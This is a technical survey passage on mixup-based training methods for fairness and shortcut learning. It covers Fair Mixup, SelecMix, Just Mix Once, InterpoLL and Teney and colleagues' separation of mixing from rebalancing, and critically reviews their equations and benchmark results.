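Let f(x) be the predicted probability that a person has a high income. *Demographic parity* requires the predictions to have the same distribution for women and men. A common relaxation compares only the averages:

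gap = |average f(x) over women − average f(x) over men|

Training can add a multiple of this gap to the loss. But a classifier can have a small gap on its training examples and a larger one on new people. Chuang and Mroueh therefore constrain the predictions between the two populations as well. They blend a random woman x₀ with a random man x₁ and write μ(t) for the average prediction over all such pairs:

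μ(t) = average of f(tx₀ + (1 − t)x₁)

As t goes from 0 to 1, the blends change from men to women. Fair Mixup minimises

average loss + c · ∫₀¹ |dμ/dt| dt

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The integral adds up all the rises and falls of the average prediction along the path. Suppose the average is 0.30 for men and 0.30 for women but reaches 0.45 halfway. The gap is zero, yet the integral is 0.30. If the average instead rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.30, both are 0.10. The integral is never smaller than the gap, and for a linear classifier the two are always equal, so the path matters only for non-linear models.

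Chuang and Mroueh compute the slope dμ/dt by averaging ∇f · (x₀ − x₁) over the blends, with one value of t per batch. The blends have no labels, and the classification loss uses unmixed examples. Fair Mixup penalises only a change in the average score from one attribute value to the other, whereas random mixup penalises the squared change in the score for each pair of images, whether the class or the attribute causes it.

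Chuang and Mroueh explain the difference between the two penalties using a classifier with fixed features and a linear last layer. They use squared penalties and a simple linear loss so that the best weights have an exact formula. Penalising the gap reduces the weight along one direction, the difference between the average features of the two populations. Fair Mixup reduces it along every direction in which the average features change on the path from one population to the other. If the path bends, Fair Mixup can therefore detect a dependence on gender that comparing only the endpoints would miss.

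Fair Mixup was tested on three kinds of data: census records of over 40,000 people, with income as the class and gender as the attribute; CelebA, with gender as the attribute and attractiveness, smiling or wavy hair as the class; and 22,835 online comments that mention Black or Asian people, labelled toxic or not. Each method was run at several penalty strengths, and its average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, was plotted against the gap between groups. Fair Mixup gave a better trade-off between precision and the gap than penalising the gap directly or training against an adversary that tries to guess the attribute. On CelebA, mixing internal representations worked better than mixing pixels.

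The direct gap penalty did better than Fair Mixup on the training examples from the census data but worse on the test examples. This supports the idea that Fair Mixup's path penalty helps fairness carry over to new people. Fair Mixup's advantage was small for *equalized odds*, which compares average predictions within each class. When the researchers converted the predictions to yes-or-no decisions at nine thresholds, the two penalties performed similarly on that criterion.

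*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) later tested whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies in each of many overlapping demographic groups. Fair Mixup reduced the mismatches only when it handled one group at a time, as in its original design, but random mixup consistently made predictors fairer. The useful part of Fair Mixup was learning from blended examples, while balancing the training data by group membership and penalising unfairness both made the results worse.

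Demographic parity would be the wrong goal for Waterbirds. In the training set, 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the birds on land. A perfect classifier therefore has a gap of 0.84, and penalizing that gap would push it towards mistakes. The version for equalized odds avoids this problem by following a separate path within each class, such as from waterbirds on water to waterbirds on land. It blends the same pairs as LISA's same-class rule, so it also needs examples of the rare group.

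LISA trains the network to label every blend of two waterbirds "waterbird", whereas Fair Mixup requires only that the average prediction stay constant along the path. A classifier that gives every bird a 50% probability of being a waterbird satisfies that requirement. The rest of the loss discourages such a classifier, but worsening predictions for waterbirds on water can reduce Fair Mixup's penalty itself as easily as improving predictions for waterbirds on land.

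## Choosing pairs when the attribute is not recorded

LISA needs the attribute of every training example. Most data sets record only the class, and adding the attribute later takes work and is possible only if someone has identified it. Several methods therefore estimate which training examples are conflicting and use those estimates to choose pairs.

### Guessing from a network's mistakes

The methods all assume that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature, or that a small network learns little besides the shortcut. If so, a briefly trained or small network should misclassify mostly conflicting examples.

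Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how good this guess should be. Let ρ be the share of training examples whose attribute agrees with their class, and suppose that the network's prediction follows the attribute except with a small probability ε. The network then misclassifies a share ε of the common examples and 1 − ε of the conflicting ones, so the share of conflicting examples among its mistakes is

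(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, 72% of the mistakes would be conflicting images. The network would misclassify about 235 of the 240 conflicting images and 91 of the 4,555 others. At ε = 0.05, only half of the mistakes would be conflicting images, because a 5% error rate on the much larger common groups would produce as many mistakes as the rare groups do.

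Measured guesses are worse than that. *Just Mix Once* gives the counts for Waterbirds when the first network trains for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the data:

| Epochs | Conflicting images misclassified | Other images misclassified | Conflicting share of mistakes | Share of the 240 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 107 | 290 | 27% | 45% |
| 40 | 115 | 153 | 43% | 48% |
| 60 | 110 | 128 | 46% | 46% |

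More than half of the conflicting images are not flagged, and most of the flagged images come from the common groups. If training stops too early, the network still makes many mistakes on ordinary images. If it continues for long enough, the network can memorise the rare images, as the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues did, leaving no mistakes to guess from.

The assumption that mistakes identify the conflicting examples can also fail. Garg and colleagues point out that a model classifies conflicting examples correctly if their own features are easy to learn. Its mistakes also include mislabelled examples, whatever their attribute, and pictures that are hard for other reasons, such as a distant or half-hidden bird.

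### SelecMix

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, use the same two kinds of pair as LISA but replace the recorded attribute with a measure of similarity. They train an auxiliary network alongside the classifier. It maps each image i to a vector zᵢ of length 1, and the product zᵢ·zⱼ measures how similar two images are. Within a batch, the similarities become probabilities:

pᵢₖ = exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)

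The sum runs over all images j in the batch except i, and τ = 0.2 sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The standard version of this *contrastive* training raises pᵢₖ for images of the same class. Early on, the vectors cluster by attribute, for instance by the colour of a digit. Later, the training also pulls together digits of one class that have different colours, and the clusters become a poor guide to colour. Hwang and colleagues therefore weight each pair by its current probability:

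L = −Σᵢ (1/|Pᵢ|) Σₖ (pᵢₖ)^0.7 ln pᵢₖ

Here k runs over Pᵢ, the other images in the batch with the same class as i, and training treats the weight as a constant. If one pair has 100 times the probability of another, it gets 25 times the weight. Two 7s in the usual colour are close together from early in training and dominate the loss. A 7 in an unusual colour contributes little to the loss and tends to stay near other digits of its colour.

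SelecMix pairs each image with another from the same batch. For each batch, it randomly chooses whether partners will be the least similar image of the same class or the most similar image of a different class. The original image gets a weight λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5, and the partner gets the remaining weight, which averages 75%. The mixed image takes only the partner's label.

The partner gets more weight because it is more likely to be the conflicting example. If 99.5% of the 7s have the usual colour, the original image probably has it too, and its partner, the 7 that looks least like it, probably has a different colour. The larger weight keeps the blend close to that rare example.

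SelecMix keeps only one label so that blending images from different classes doesn't reward a classifier for using the shortcut. Suppose 0s are usually red, and a red 0 is the original image and a red 3 its partner. Their blend is also red. With λ = 0.25, ordinary mixup would label it 25% "0" and 75% "3", and the "0" share would reward the classifier for associating red with 0. SelecMix labels the blend only "3".

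The cross-class rule relies on at least one of two such examples being conflicting. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) describes a setting in which exactly one is conflicting, because an attribute value shared by most examples of one class occurs in only a minority of examples in every other class. CelebA does not meet that condition because women outnumber men among both the blond and the dark-haired people. A blond woman and a dark-haired woman therefore each belong to the majority of their class.

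Even a perfect similarity measure can only select partners from the batch. Hwang and colleagues used batches of 256 for their ten-class data sets. If 0.5% of examples are conflicting, a batch contains 1.3 of them on average, and the chance that at least one has the same class as a given image is about 12%. Otherwise, the same-class rule blends two ordinary images. Still, conflicting examples are partners in about 12% of blends, 24 times their original frequency of 0.5%. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that SelecMix gives conflicting examples more weight in this way as well as creating new blends.

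### How much SelecMix gains, and when the guess fails

The main tests used three data sets. In this version of Colored MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own usual colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class of photograph has its own usual defect, such as blur for dogs. In both test sets, this association no longer holds. BFFHQ contains photographs of faces, with age as the class and gender as the attribute, and its test set consists entirely of conflicting examples.

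| Data set | Conflicting examples | Ordinary training | Random mixup | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.7% | 36.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.1% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.3% | 23.5% | 38.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.0% | 43.4% | 54.0% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.2% | 52.8% | 71.6% |

Hwang and colleagues report the best test accuracy that each method reached during training. This overstates every method's accuracy, but the gaps between methods are too large for that to explain them. Random mixup never raised accuracy by more than 1.4 points, and on Colored MNIST it lowered accuracy by four to six points when 1%, 2% or 5% of the examples were conflicting. Colour is nearly constant within each digit class in that dataset, so one would expect mixup to do harm there, given Chidambaram and Ge's theorem.

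On face photographs from UTKFace, SelecMix raised accuracy from 74.1% to 77.0% with gender as the class and age as the attribute, and by less than one percentage point in three other combinations of class and attribute. Two earlier methods built on the early-learning assumption did worse than ordinary training in all four combinations. The large gains come from data to which the experimenters deliberately added shortcuts, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that such data satisfy the assumption by construction.

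Hwang and colleagues tested how much accuracy depends on guessing the attribute well. They used Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting examples and combined SelecMix with Learning from Failure, a method that gives more weight to examples on which a deliberately biased network does poorly. Learning from Failure alone reached 33.5%. Adding SelecMix raised this to 43.7%, compared with 43.4% when the pairs were chosen using the true attribute, so guessing the attribute did not reduce accuracy on these data. They then replaced their auxiliary network with the biased network from Learning from Failure and tried three measures of similarity. Same-class pairs still helped, with accuracies of 38.6% to 40.8%, but cross-class pairs gave 31.0% to 34.2%, which is no real improvement and in one case a loss.

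Choosing the wrong partner from the same class does little damage because the label remains correct. When the wrong partner comes from another class, the blend is typically an ordinary 3 in the usual colour for 3s, with a faint 0 over it. It is labelled "3", so it repeats the shortcut from colour to digit and adds noise.

The results on BFFHQ fit this account less well. A linear classifier attached to the auxiliary network identified gender with only 59.1% accuracy, little better than chance. SelecMix still gained 15.4 points, and choosing pairs by the recorded gender raised accuracy only slightly further, to 75.0%. Perhaps occasional correct pairs are enough, or part of the gain may come from pairing faces that differ in ways unrelated to gender.

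If the network learns the core feature first, the similarity measure compares birds instead of backgrounds. The cross-class rule would then blend waterbirds with the landbirds that look most like them and give the blend only one of the two labels. This would make the bird's shape a less reliable predictor of the label during training and could lead the classifier to rely more on the background. Hwang and colleagues warn that in the worst case the method could increase reliance on the shortcut, and they know of no way to tell in advance whether the assumption holds.

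Label noise makes the guess harder, because a mislabelled ordinary example looks like a conflicting one. Hwang and colleagues took training sets with 1% conflicting examples and gave random labels to between 0.5% and 5% of the images. At 5%, mislabelled images outnumber conflicting ones by more than four to one. SelecMix stayed more accurate than the methods it was compared with, and they suggest that mixing itself makes it robust. They did not repeat the experiment without mixing to test this explanation, but it is plausible for same-class pairs. If a 3 mislabelled "7" is paired with a real 7, the blend labelled "7" at least contains some of a 7.

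Hwang and colleagues also compared SelecMix's mixing recipe with LISA's when the attribute was recorded, using the same kinds of pair. With 0.5% conflicting examples, SelecMix reached 70.6% on Colored MNIST and LISA 60.9%; on Corrupted CIFAR-10, they reached 37.0% and 32.7%. With 5%, the gaps shrank to 1.5 and 1.9 points. LISA divides the weight evenly on average and mixes the labels, whereas SelecMix gives the conflicting partner more weight and keeps its label. If shifting weight towards that partner helps this much, the obvious next step is to give it all the weight and not mix at all, which Hwang and colleagues did not try.

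The closest comparison to SelecMix is Just Train Twice, which oversamples the mistakes of a first network without mixing them. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting examples, Just Train Twice reached 62.4% and SelecMix reached 83.6%. But the two methods differ in how they guess which examples conflict and in how often they sample them, so the gap does not measure the effect of mixing.

### Just Mix Once

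*Just Mix Once* takes its guess directly from a network's mistakes, in the same way as Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, the procedure is:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for 40 epochs.
2. Divide the training images into those it misclassifies and those it gets right.
3. Train the network again on blends of one misclassified and one correctly classified image of the same class, keeping their common label.

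Blending happens at a randomly chosen layer. For half the epochs, the mixing weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and for the other half it comes from a skewed distribution meant to favour the misclassified image. Drawing the weight uniformly in every epoch had given worse results than Just Train Twice.

Both images in a pair have the same class, so a wrong guess can waste the pair but never produces a wrong label. If the guess after 40 epochs is equally accurate in both classes, about 43% of the pairs combine a conflicting image with a common one, compared with about 10% for random same-class pairs and 100% for LISA's. Most of the remaining 57% combine two common images.

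The paper reports these worst-group accuracies, with recorded groups available only for the validation images unless the table indicates otherwise:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 82.8% | 72.6% |
| Just Mix Once | 88.5% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Group DRO, with groups recorded in training | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

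MultiNLI (MNLI) consists of pairs of sentences. The classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation, which is common in contradictions.

Oversampling the mistakes without mixing, as Just Train Twice does, achieves most of the improvement. Mixing is ahead by 1.8 points on Waterbirds and 1.6 on CelebA, and level on MultiNLI. The first two leads come from the best of five runs, so they are weak evidence. This comparison is closer to a test of mixing than the one for SelecMix because both methods rely on a first network's mistakes, but they still differ in how often they use the misclassified examples. On Waterbirds, the 268 images misclassified after 40 epochs are 5.6% of the training set and fill half the places in the mixed pairs, while Just Train Twice repeats its misclassified images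 a chosen number of times. The mixing paper also compares its pairs with random same-class pairs, which did much worse on Waterbirds, but it doesn't test training on the same pairs unmixed.

Identifying the conflicting images more accurately did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the method reached 86.1% with the true division into conflicting and other images, but 88.5% with a guess that missed over half of the conflicting ones. On CelebA, the true division did slightly better, 85.6% against 84.4%. The distribution of the mixing weight mattered more, and using uniform weights throughout with the true division raised accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%. The layer at which images were mixed also mattered. With guessed pairs and uniform weights, mixing pixels gave 77.7% and mixing at a random layer gave 87.8%.

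A very bad guess does harm, however. When the first network was trained for only 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 64.2%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. Even that result required validation images with recorded groups to choose the final model. Choosing it by average accuracy, which needs no recorded groups, gave 39.7%. With 30 to 60 epochs of training for the first network, choosing by average accuracy gave about 82%, but with 100 epochs it gave 69.0%. Someone without any recorded groups would therefore have no direct way to check when to stop training the first network.

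### InterpoLL

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) apply a similar idea to text in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*. Their method, InterpoLL, trains a small language model, TinyBERT, in the ordinary way. It then treats the training examples that TinyBERT misclassifies as minority examples and the rest as majority examples.

The main model, BERT-base, then trains on both kinds. It processes minority examples unchanged. For each majority example xᵢ, InterpoLL draws a random minority example xⱼ of the same class and replaces the representation of xᵢ with

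z = (1 − λ) f(xᵢ) + λ f(xⱼ)

where f is the model up to its last hidden layer and λ is uniform between 0 and 0.5. The majority example thus moves up to halfway towards the minority one, and a quarter of the way on average. Its label stays the same.

SelecMix gives the conflicting example the larger weight, while InterpoLL gives it the smaller one. When Korakakis and colleagues reversed InterpoLL, moving minority examples towards majority ones, accuracy on minority examples fell. This is compatible with SelecMix's results because InterpoLL also trains on every minority example unblended, whereas SelecMix in its basic form trains only on blends.

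Suppose two classes are equally common, 5% of the examples are conflicting, the guess is perfect and the representation has one number for the attribute. The correlation between class and attribute is then 0.90 in ordinary training. InterpoLL lowers it to about 0.70, while LISA would lower it to zero. InterpoLL also raises the conflicting examples' share of the total weight in the representations from 5% to about 29%, counting both unblended examples and their portions of blends.

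To test whether a model trained on MNLI relies on a shortcut, Korakakis and colleagues used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words. In MNLI, shared words usually mean that the first sentence implies the second, and in many HANS pairs it does not. For CivilComments, they measured accuracy on the minority group. The averages over five runs were:

| Method | MNLI, ordinary test | HANS | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority |
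|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| Random mixup | 84.7% | 69.3% | 84.9% | 66.9% |
| LISA | 84.5% | 72.2% | 84.4% | 70.7% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 84.7% | 73.9% |

InterpoLL gained 13.2 points on HANS and 10.4 on CivilComments with almost no loss of average accuracy. It did better than LISA and group DRO, although both use recorded groups. Random mixup produced about half of the gain on HANS and a third on CivilComments. Random mixup also helped on CivilComments in the comparison by Han and colleagues, where its gain was larger.

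InterpoLL also helped eight larger language models, all from 2020 or earlier, with between about 340 million and 3 billion parameters. Their average accuracy over five test sets that differ from the training data rose by 5.4 to 6.7 points. On HANS the gains were 4.4 to 6.6 points, about half of BERT-base's or less, partly because most of the larger models already did better under ordinary training. BERT-large scored 73.8% that way, so more parameters alone improved accuracy nearly as much as InterpoLL did for BERT-base. The gains were larger, from 9.4 to 16.5 points, on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning.

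### Whether InterpoLL removes the shortcut

Better accuracy on conflicting examples could come from a general shift in predictions, so Korakakis and colleagues tested for the shortcut directly. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the shortcut attribute from the main model's representations, and measured how much the representations help compress a list of the attribute values. Greater compression means the shortcut is easier to extract.

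| Training | Shared words | Second sentence contained in the first | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 0.3 |
| Group DRO | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 2.9 ± 0.5 | 2.9 ± 0.3 |
| InterpoLL | 2.7 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.2 |

They conclude that InterpoLL reduces the presence of shortcuts in the representations, but every difference from ordinary training is within one standard deviation. The probe's accuracy for shared words was 86.9% after ordinary training and 86.7% after InterpoLL. The figures support a weaker claim, that InterpoLL does not make shortcuts easier to extract, as several other methods did. (In these results, the rows for Just Train Twice and another method, PoE, are identical down to the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.)

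A model can represent a shortcut while hardly using it, as LISA's network did on Waterbirds. InterpoLL raised accuracy on HANS by 13 points, but the probe detected almost as much shortcut information as before, so the improvement probably comes from how the final layer uses the representation. This weakens one argument for InterpoLL, that competing methods improve only the final layer.

An experiment with a planted shortcut gives better evidence. Korakakis and colleagues added a prefix to the second sentence of each MNLI training example. The prefix contained the correct label with probability p and a random label otherwise. In the test set, the label in the prefix was always random.

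| Probability of a correct prefix | Ordinary training | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.4 | 75.2% | 75.1% |
| 0.6 | 60.9% | 73.5% |
| 0.8 | 55.9% | 72.9% |

InterpoLL made no difference when the prefix was unreliable and gained 12.6 and 17.0 points when the prefix was usually right. A general improvement in accuracy would have appeared in all four rows, so the method seems to have reduced reliance on the shortcut here, whether through blending or through the extra weight on minority examples.

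Korakakis and colleagues checked the guess by measuring the share of true minority examples that the first model misclassified. Across different first models and data sets, this share was 92.7% to 97.1%, far above the 48% that *Just Mix Once* achieved on Waterbirds. They do not report what share of the flagged examples were minority examples. Without that, the figure means little, because a model that misclassified everything would find every minority example. Replacing TinyBERT with other first models changed accuracy on HANS by less than one point, but all of those models found most of the minority examples, so this does not show how a bad guess would affect accuracy.

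Mixing an example with a partner of the same class, as *Just Mix Once* does, keeps the label correct unless the partner is mislabelled. In a test with 5% false labels, InterpoLL scored 64.8% on the ordinary MNLI test, compared with 41.8% for ordinary training. The 41.8% is hard to believe, because ordinary training still reached 83% with 20% random labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Zhang and colleagues. On CivilComments, which has two classes, ordinary training averaged 44.3% with 5% false labels, which is worse than random guessing. Something other than the noise probably went wrong in the MNLI and CivilComments runs.

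Korakakis and colleagues compared InterpoLL with other ways of mixing and with methods that only reweight examples, but they did not train on the same majority and minority examples in the same proportions without blending them. Their results therefore do not show how much of InterpoLL's effect comes from blending and how much comes from giving minority examples about a quarter of the weight in every majority example's representation.

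### Later uses of the guess

Several papers from 2026 use similar guesses without mixing examples. Garg and colleagues build the guess into the classifier by giving each class an "easy" and a "hard" output. Examples that the network misclassifies in the first round of training become the hard ones in the next, and a new image is assigned the class of whichever output is highest. This method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without recorded groups, even for validation. *Just Mix Once* reached 88.5% and 84.4% with recorded groups in the validation set. The experiments differ in too many ways to rank the methods, but the same kind of guess can evidently produce similar accuracy without mixing.

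The hard output for landbirds captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the easy output kept 92.3% of the landbirds on land. At these rates, the hard output for the training set would contain 151 landbirds on water and as many as 269 landbirds on land. Garg and colleagues name this as a risk when one group is much larger than another.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use a score to select training examples. They find that common measures of an example's difficulty depend largely on the shortcut. These measures are therefore useful for finding examples that conflict with the shortcut, but they miss examples whose core feature is hard to recognise. Their score separates the two kinds of difficulty, and ordinary training on the selected examples, in some cases only 10% of the data, did better than the methods they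 compared it with.

Other papers try to make the guess more reliable. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) warns that a pattern found in one model's features may combine the shortcut with noise or with real differences in content. It therefore takes candidates from several representations of the same examples and tests each candidate in the model that needs correcting. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses the model's mistakes to propose candidate shortcuts and then edits the inputs. It also considers data with several shortcuts, where correcting some can lower accuracy on groups affected by the others. The three mixing methods could run into the same problem, because dividing predictions into right and wrong does not distinguish one shortcut from another.

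## Separating the effect of mixing from the effect of rebalancing

Choosing pairs by class and attribute changes both the training images and how often each group appears, so comparisons with ordinary training or random mixup can't show which change produced the gains. Damien Teney, Jindong Wang and Ehsan Abbasnejad separated the two effects in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (final version 2024).

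### How a pairing rule changes the class balance

Selective mixup draws the first example of each pair at random, so the first examples have the same class shares as the training set. It draws the partner only from examples that meet the rule. Suppose the rule is "different class", and class i makes up a share pᵢ of the data. A first example of class i then gets a partner of class j with probability pⱼ/(1 − pᵢ), and the share of class j among all partners is

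p̃ⱼ = Σ pᵢpⱼ/(1 − pᵢ)

where the sum runs over every class i except j. Each image has half the weight in a blend on average, so the overall share of class j in training is (pⱼ + p̃ⱼ)/2. With three classes that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the data, the result is:

| Class | Share of first examples | Share of partners | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 25% | 48% |
| B | 20% | 49% | 34% |
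| C | 10% | 26% | 18% |

Class A loses ground because it can never be its own partner, and seven out of ten first examples belong to it.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper generalises this. It uses entropy to measure how even the class shares are:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally common. According to the theorem, H(p) ≤ H((p + p̃)/2), so the "different class" rule never makes the classes less even. In the example, entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.03, where the maximum for three classes is 1.10. With two classes, every pair contains one example of each, so the rule balances them exactly, whatever their original shares.

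The proof assumes that class j makes up (1 − pⱼ)/(C − 1) of the partners, where C is the number of classes. That would be right if the sampler first picked one of the other classes at random and then an example from it, which would turn class shares of 70/20/10 into 42.5/30/27.5. The theorem still holds for the sampler that the paper defines, which multiplies each class's share by a factor that is smaller for larger classes and never changes the classes' order of size. Together, these two properties guarantee that entropy doesn't fall.

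### Group shares in Waterbirds before any mixing

A rule that involves both class and attribute changes the shares of the groups. Take the rule "same attribute, different class" on Waterbirds. There are 1,241 training images with a water background. Each of the 1,057 waterbirds among them gets a landbird on water as its partner, and each of the 184 landbirds gets a waterbird on water. One pass therefore uses both groups 1,241 times. By the same reasoning, it uses waterbirds on land and landbirds on land 3,554 times each. Dividing by the 9,590 places in 4,795 pairs gives the last row of this table, and similar counts give the others:

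| Pairs | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 73.0% |
| Different class | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| Same class, different attribute | 11.6% | 11.6% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Same attribute, different class | 12.9% | 37.1% | 12.9% | 37.1% |

The "different class" rule balances the classes but does not remove the shortcut. The background still agrees with the class in 95% of the images, and the correlation between them rises slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90. Both rules that combine class and attribute bring the correlation to zero, but only "same attribute, different class" also balances the classes. Teney and colleagues found that this rule produced shares of 36%, 38%, 13% and 13% in their own runs.

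Before any blending happens, the rule removes the association between bird and background and multiplies the share of waterbirds on land by 32.

### Training on the selected pairs without mixing them

To measure the effect of these shares alone, Teney and colleagues trained on the selected pairs without blending them. They put both images of every pair into the batch as ordinary examples with their own labels. That doubles the batch, so they discarded half of the images at random. A batch of 64 pairs thus becomes 64 unmixed images, the same number of training inputs as 64 blends, with the same group shares on average. They call this *selective sampling*. It completes a comparison of four kinds of training:

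| | Unmixed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Ordinary training | Random mixup |
| Selected pairs | Selective sampling | Selective mixup |

Comparing ordinary training with selective sampling measures the effect of rebalancing, and comparing selective sampling with selective mixup measures the effect of mixing with group shares held fixed. Earlier studies of selective mixup did not include selective sampling.

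Teney and colleagues also trained on resampled data without any pairing, drawing all classes, all attribute values or all groups equally often. They used five data sets on which earlier work had found gains from selective mixup. Three come from Wild-Time, a collection of data sets in which the attribute is the time period and the test periods are absent from training.

| Data set | Class | Attribute | Measure |
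|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Worst-group accuracy |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comment | Identity mentioned | Worst-group accuracy |
| Yearbook | Male or female, from a school portrait | Time period | Accuracy in the worst test period |
| arXiv | One of 172 subject categories, from a paper's title | Time period | Accuracy in the worst test period |
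| MIMIC-Readmission | Whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days | Time period | AUROC in the worst test period |

AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random patient who returned than to a random patient who did not, so guessing gives 50%.

Teney and colleagues ran each method with nine random seeds and kept the model from the epoch with the best validation result. They also reran every baseline in a single code base, because published results for supposedly identical methods varied considerably, including those for resampling on Waterbirds. Some of the existing code was also faulty. The standard model for MIMIC-Readmission was about 70% accurate on data like its training data, where always predicting the larger class would be about 78% accurate. They replaced it with a simpler model that adds up one learned vector per diagnosis or treatment.

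### Where mixing helps and where it does not

On Waterbirds, rebalancing explains the whole gain from selective mixup. Random mixup did worse than ordinary training, as it did in Yao and colleagues' experiments. Drawing all four groups equally often greatly raised worst-group accuracy, and the best form of selective mixup, "same attribute, different class", matched it. The pairing rules also ranked in a similar order with and without mixing, which suggests that how well a rule works is determined by how often it draws each group.

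In the Waterbirds test set, half of each class appears on each background, so bird and background are not associated. Teney and colleagues mistakenly describe the association as reversed, but this doesn't affect their result, because worst-group accuracy is computed within each group and does not depend on how many test images the group has.

On CivilComments, "same attribute, different class" was clearly the best rule for selective mixup, but it did better when the comments were not mixed. None of the many combinations of resampling and mixing beat plain resampling with equal groups. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which lists CivilComments among the data sets where mixing is useful.

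LISA beat upweighting by 3.4 points on CivilComments, which also seems to contradict Teney and colleagues, but the experiments differ. LISA used only same-class pairs on that data set and trained a full DistilBERT, whereas Teney and colleagues mostly trained a linear classifier on the fixed output of a very small, two-layer BERT. They saw the same pattern when they trained the whole small model, but ran that check with only one seed.

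On the arXiv dataset, the effects of mixing and rebalancing add up. Every pairing rule beat ordinary training even without mixing, and random mixup also beat it. To see why the rules helped, Teney and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against the divergence between the class proportions of its training examples and those of the test set. Accuracy was higher when the proportions were closer, and mixing raised it by roughly the same amount at every divergence. As a check, they drew training examples in the test set's class proportions, which is impossible in practice. The result fell on the same line as the pairing rules.

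More balance isn't always better on these data. Sampling all 172 classes at equal rates did very badly, because the class proportions in the test period are much closer to those in training than to equal shares. Sampling the time periods at equal rates changed the class proportions less and worked much better.

The evidence that mixing itself helps is weaker on MIMIC-Readmission. Random mixup did slightly better than ordinary training, and balancing the two classes also helped. Mixing different-class pairs gave a small further gain over using the same pairs unmixed. But when Teney and colleagues paired class-balanced examples with random ones, mixing made almost no difference.

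They explain the gains on MIMIC-Readmission by the share of the larger class, which was 78.2% in the training data and 66.5% in the test data. Pairing class-balanced examples with random ones brought it to 64.3%, close to the test share. Full balancing brought it to 50%, further from the test share than the original 78.2%, but still beat ordinary training, so a closer match to the test data can't explain that gain. The choice of measure might explain it, because AUROC gives both classes equal importance whatever their shares.

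The Yearbook results are the clearest evidence that mixing itself helps. Without mixing, the only rules that improved on ordinary training required partners from different classes, which balances the numbers of men and women. With mixing, the "different class" rule no longer helped, and the "same class" rule did significantly better than ordinary training. Partners chosen by the "same class" rule have the same distribution of time periods as the rest of their class, so the rule changes no group's share, and the gain must come from mixing. The best method combined same-class mixing with class-balanced resampling.

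This gain is somewhat surprising, since Zhang and colleagues found that same-class mixing was no better than ordinary training on CIFAR-10. But their test images resembled the training images, whereas the Yearbook test portraits come from later decades than the training portraits. Blending portraits from different years might teach the network to ignore hairstyles or photographic styles that change over time, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

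The 2023 preprint attributed "much" of the improvement from selective mixup to resampling, but the final version changed this to "some". The weaker wording fits the results on the five data sets better, because resampling accounts for all of the improvement on Waterbirds and CivilComments but not on arXiv or Yearbook.

### When rebalancing makes the classifier worse

Making the classes more even can help only if the test favours a more even balance. Teney and colleagues call this property of a data set a "regression toward the mean", and they found it in all five data sets. In Yearbook, MIMIC-Readmission and arXiv, the classes are more evenly balanced in the test periods than in the training periods. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, the property comes from the use of worst-group accuracy, which treats a group of 56 training images as just as important as one of 3,498.

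If their explanation is right, selective mixup should reduce accuracy when the test set is less balanced than the training set. To test this, they swapped the periods in Yearbook, training on portraits from 1970–2010 and testing on portraits from 1930–1970, when the classes were less balanced. The methods that had improved accuracy on the original split now reduced it.

The swap changes more than the class balance. The older photographs differ in many ways from the newer ones, and a classifier might generalise less well in one direction than in the other. The paper reports that the methods that had helped before failed after the swap, and it doesn't exempt same-class mixing. If same-class mixing also became harmful, resampling can't be the reason, because mixing within a class doesn't change the class shares.

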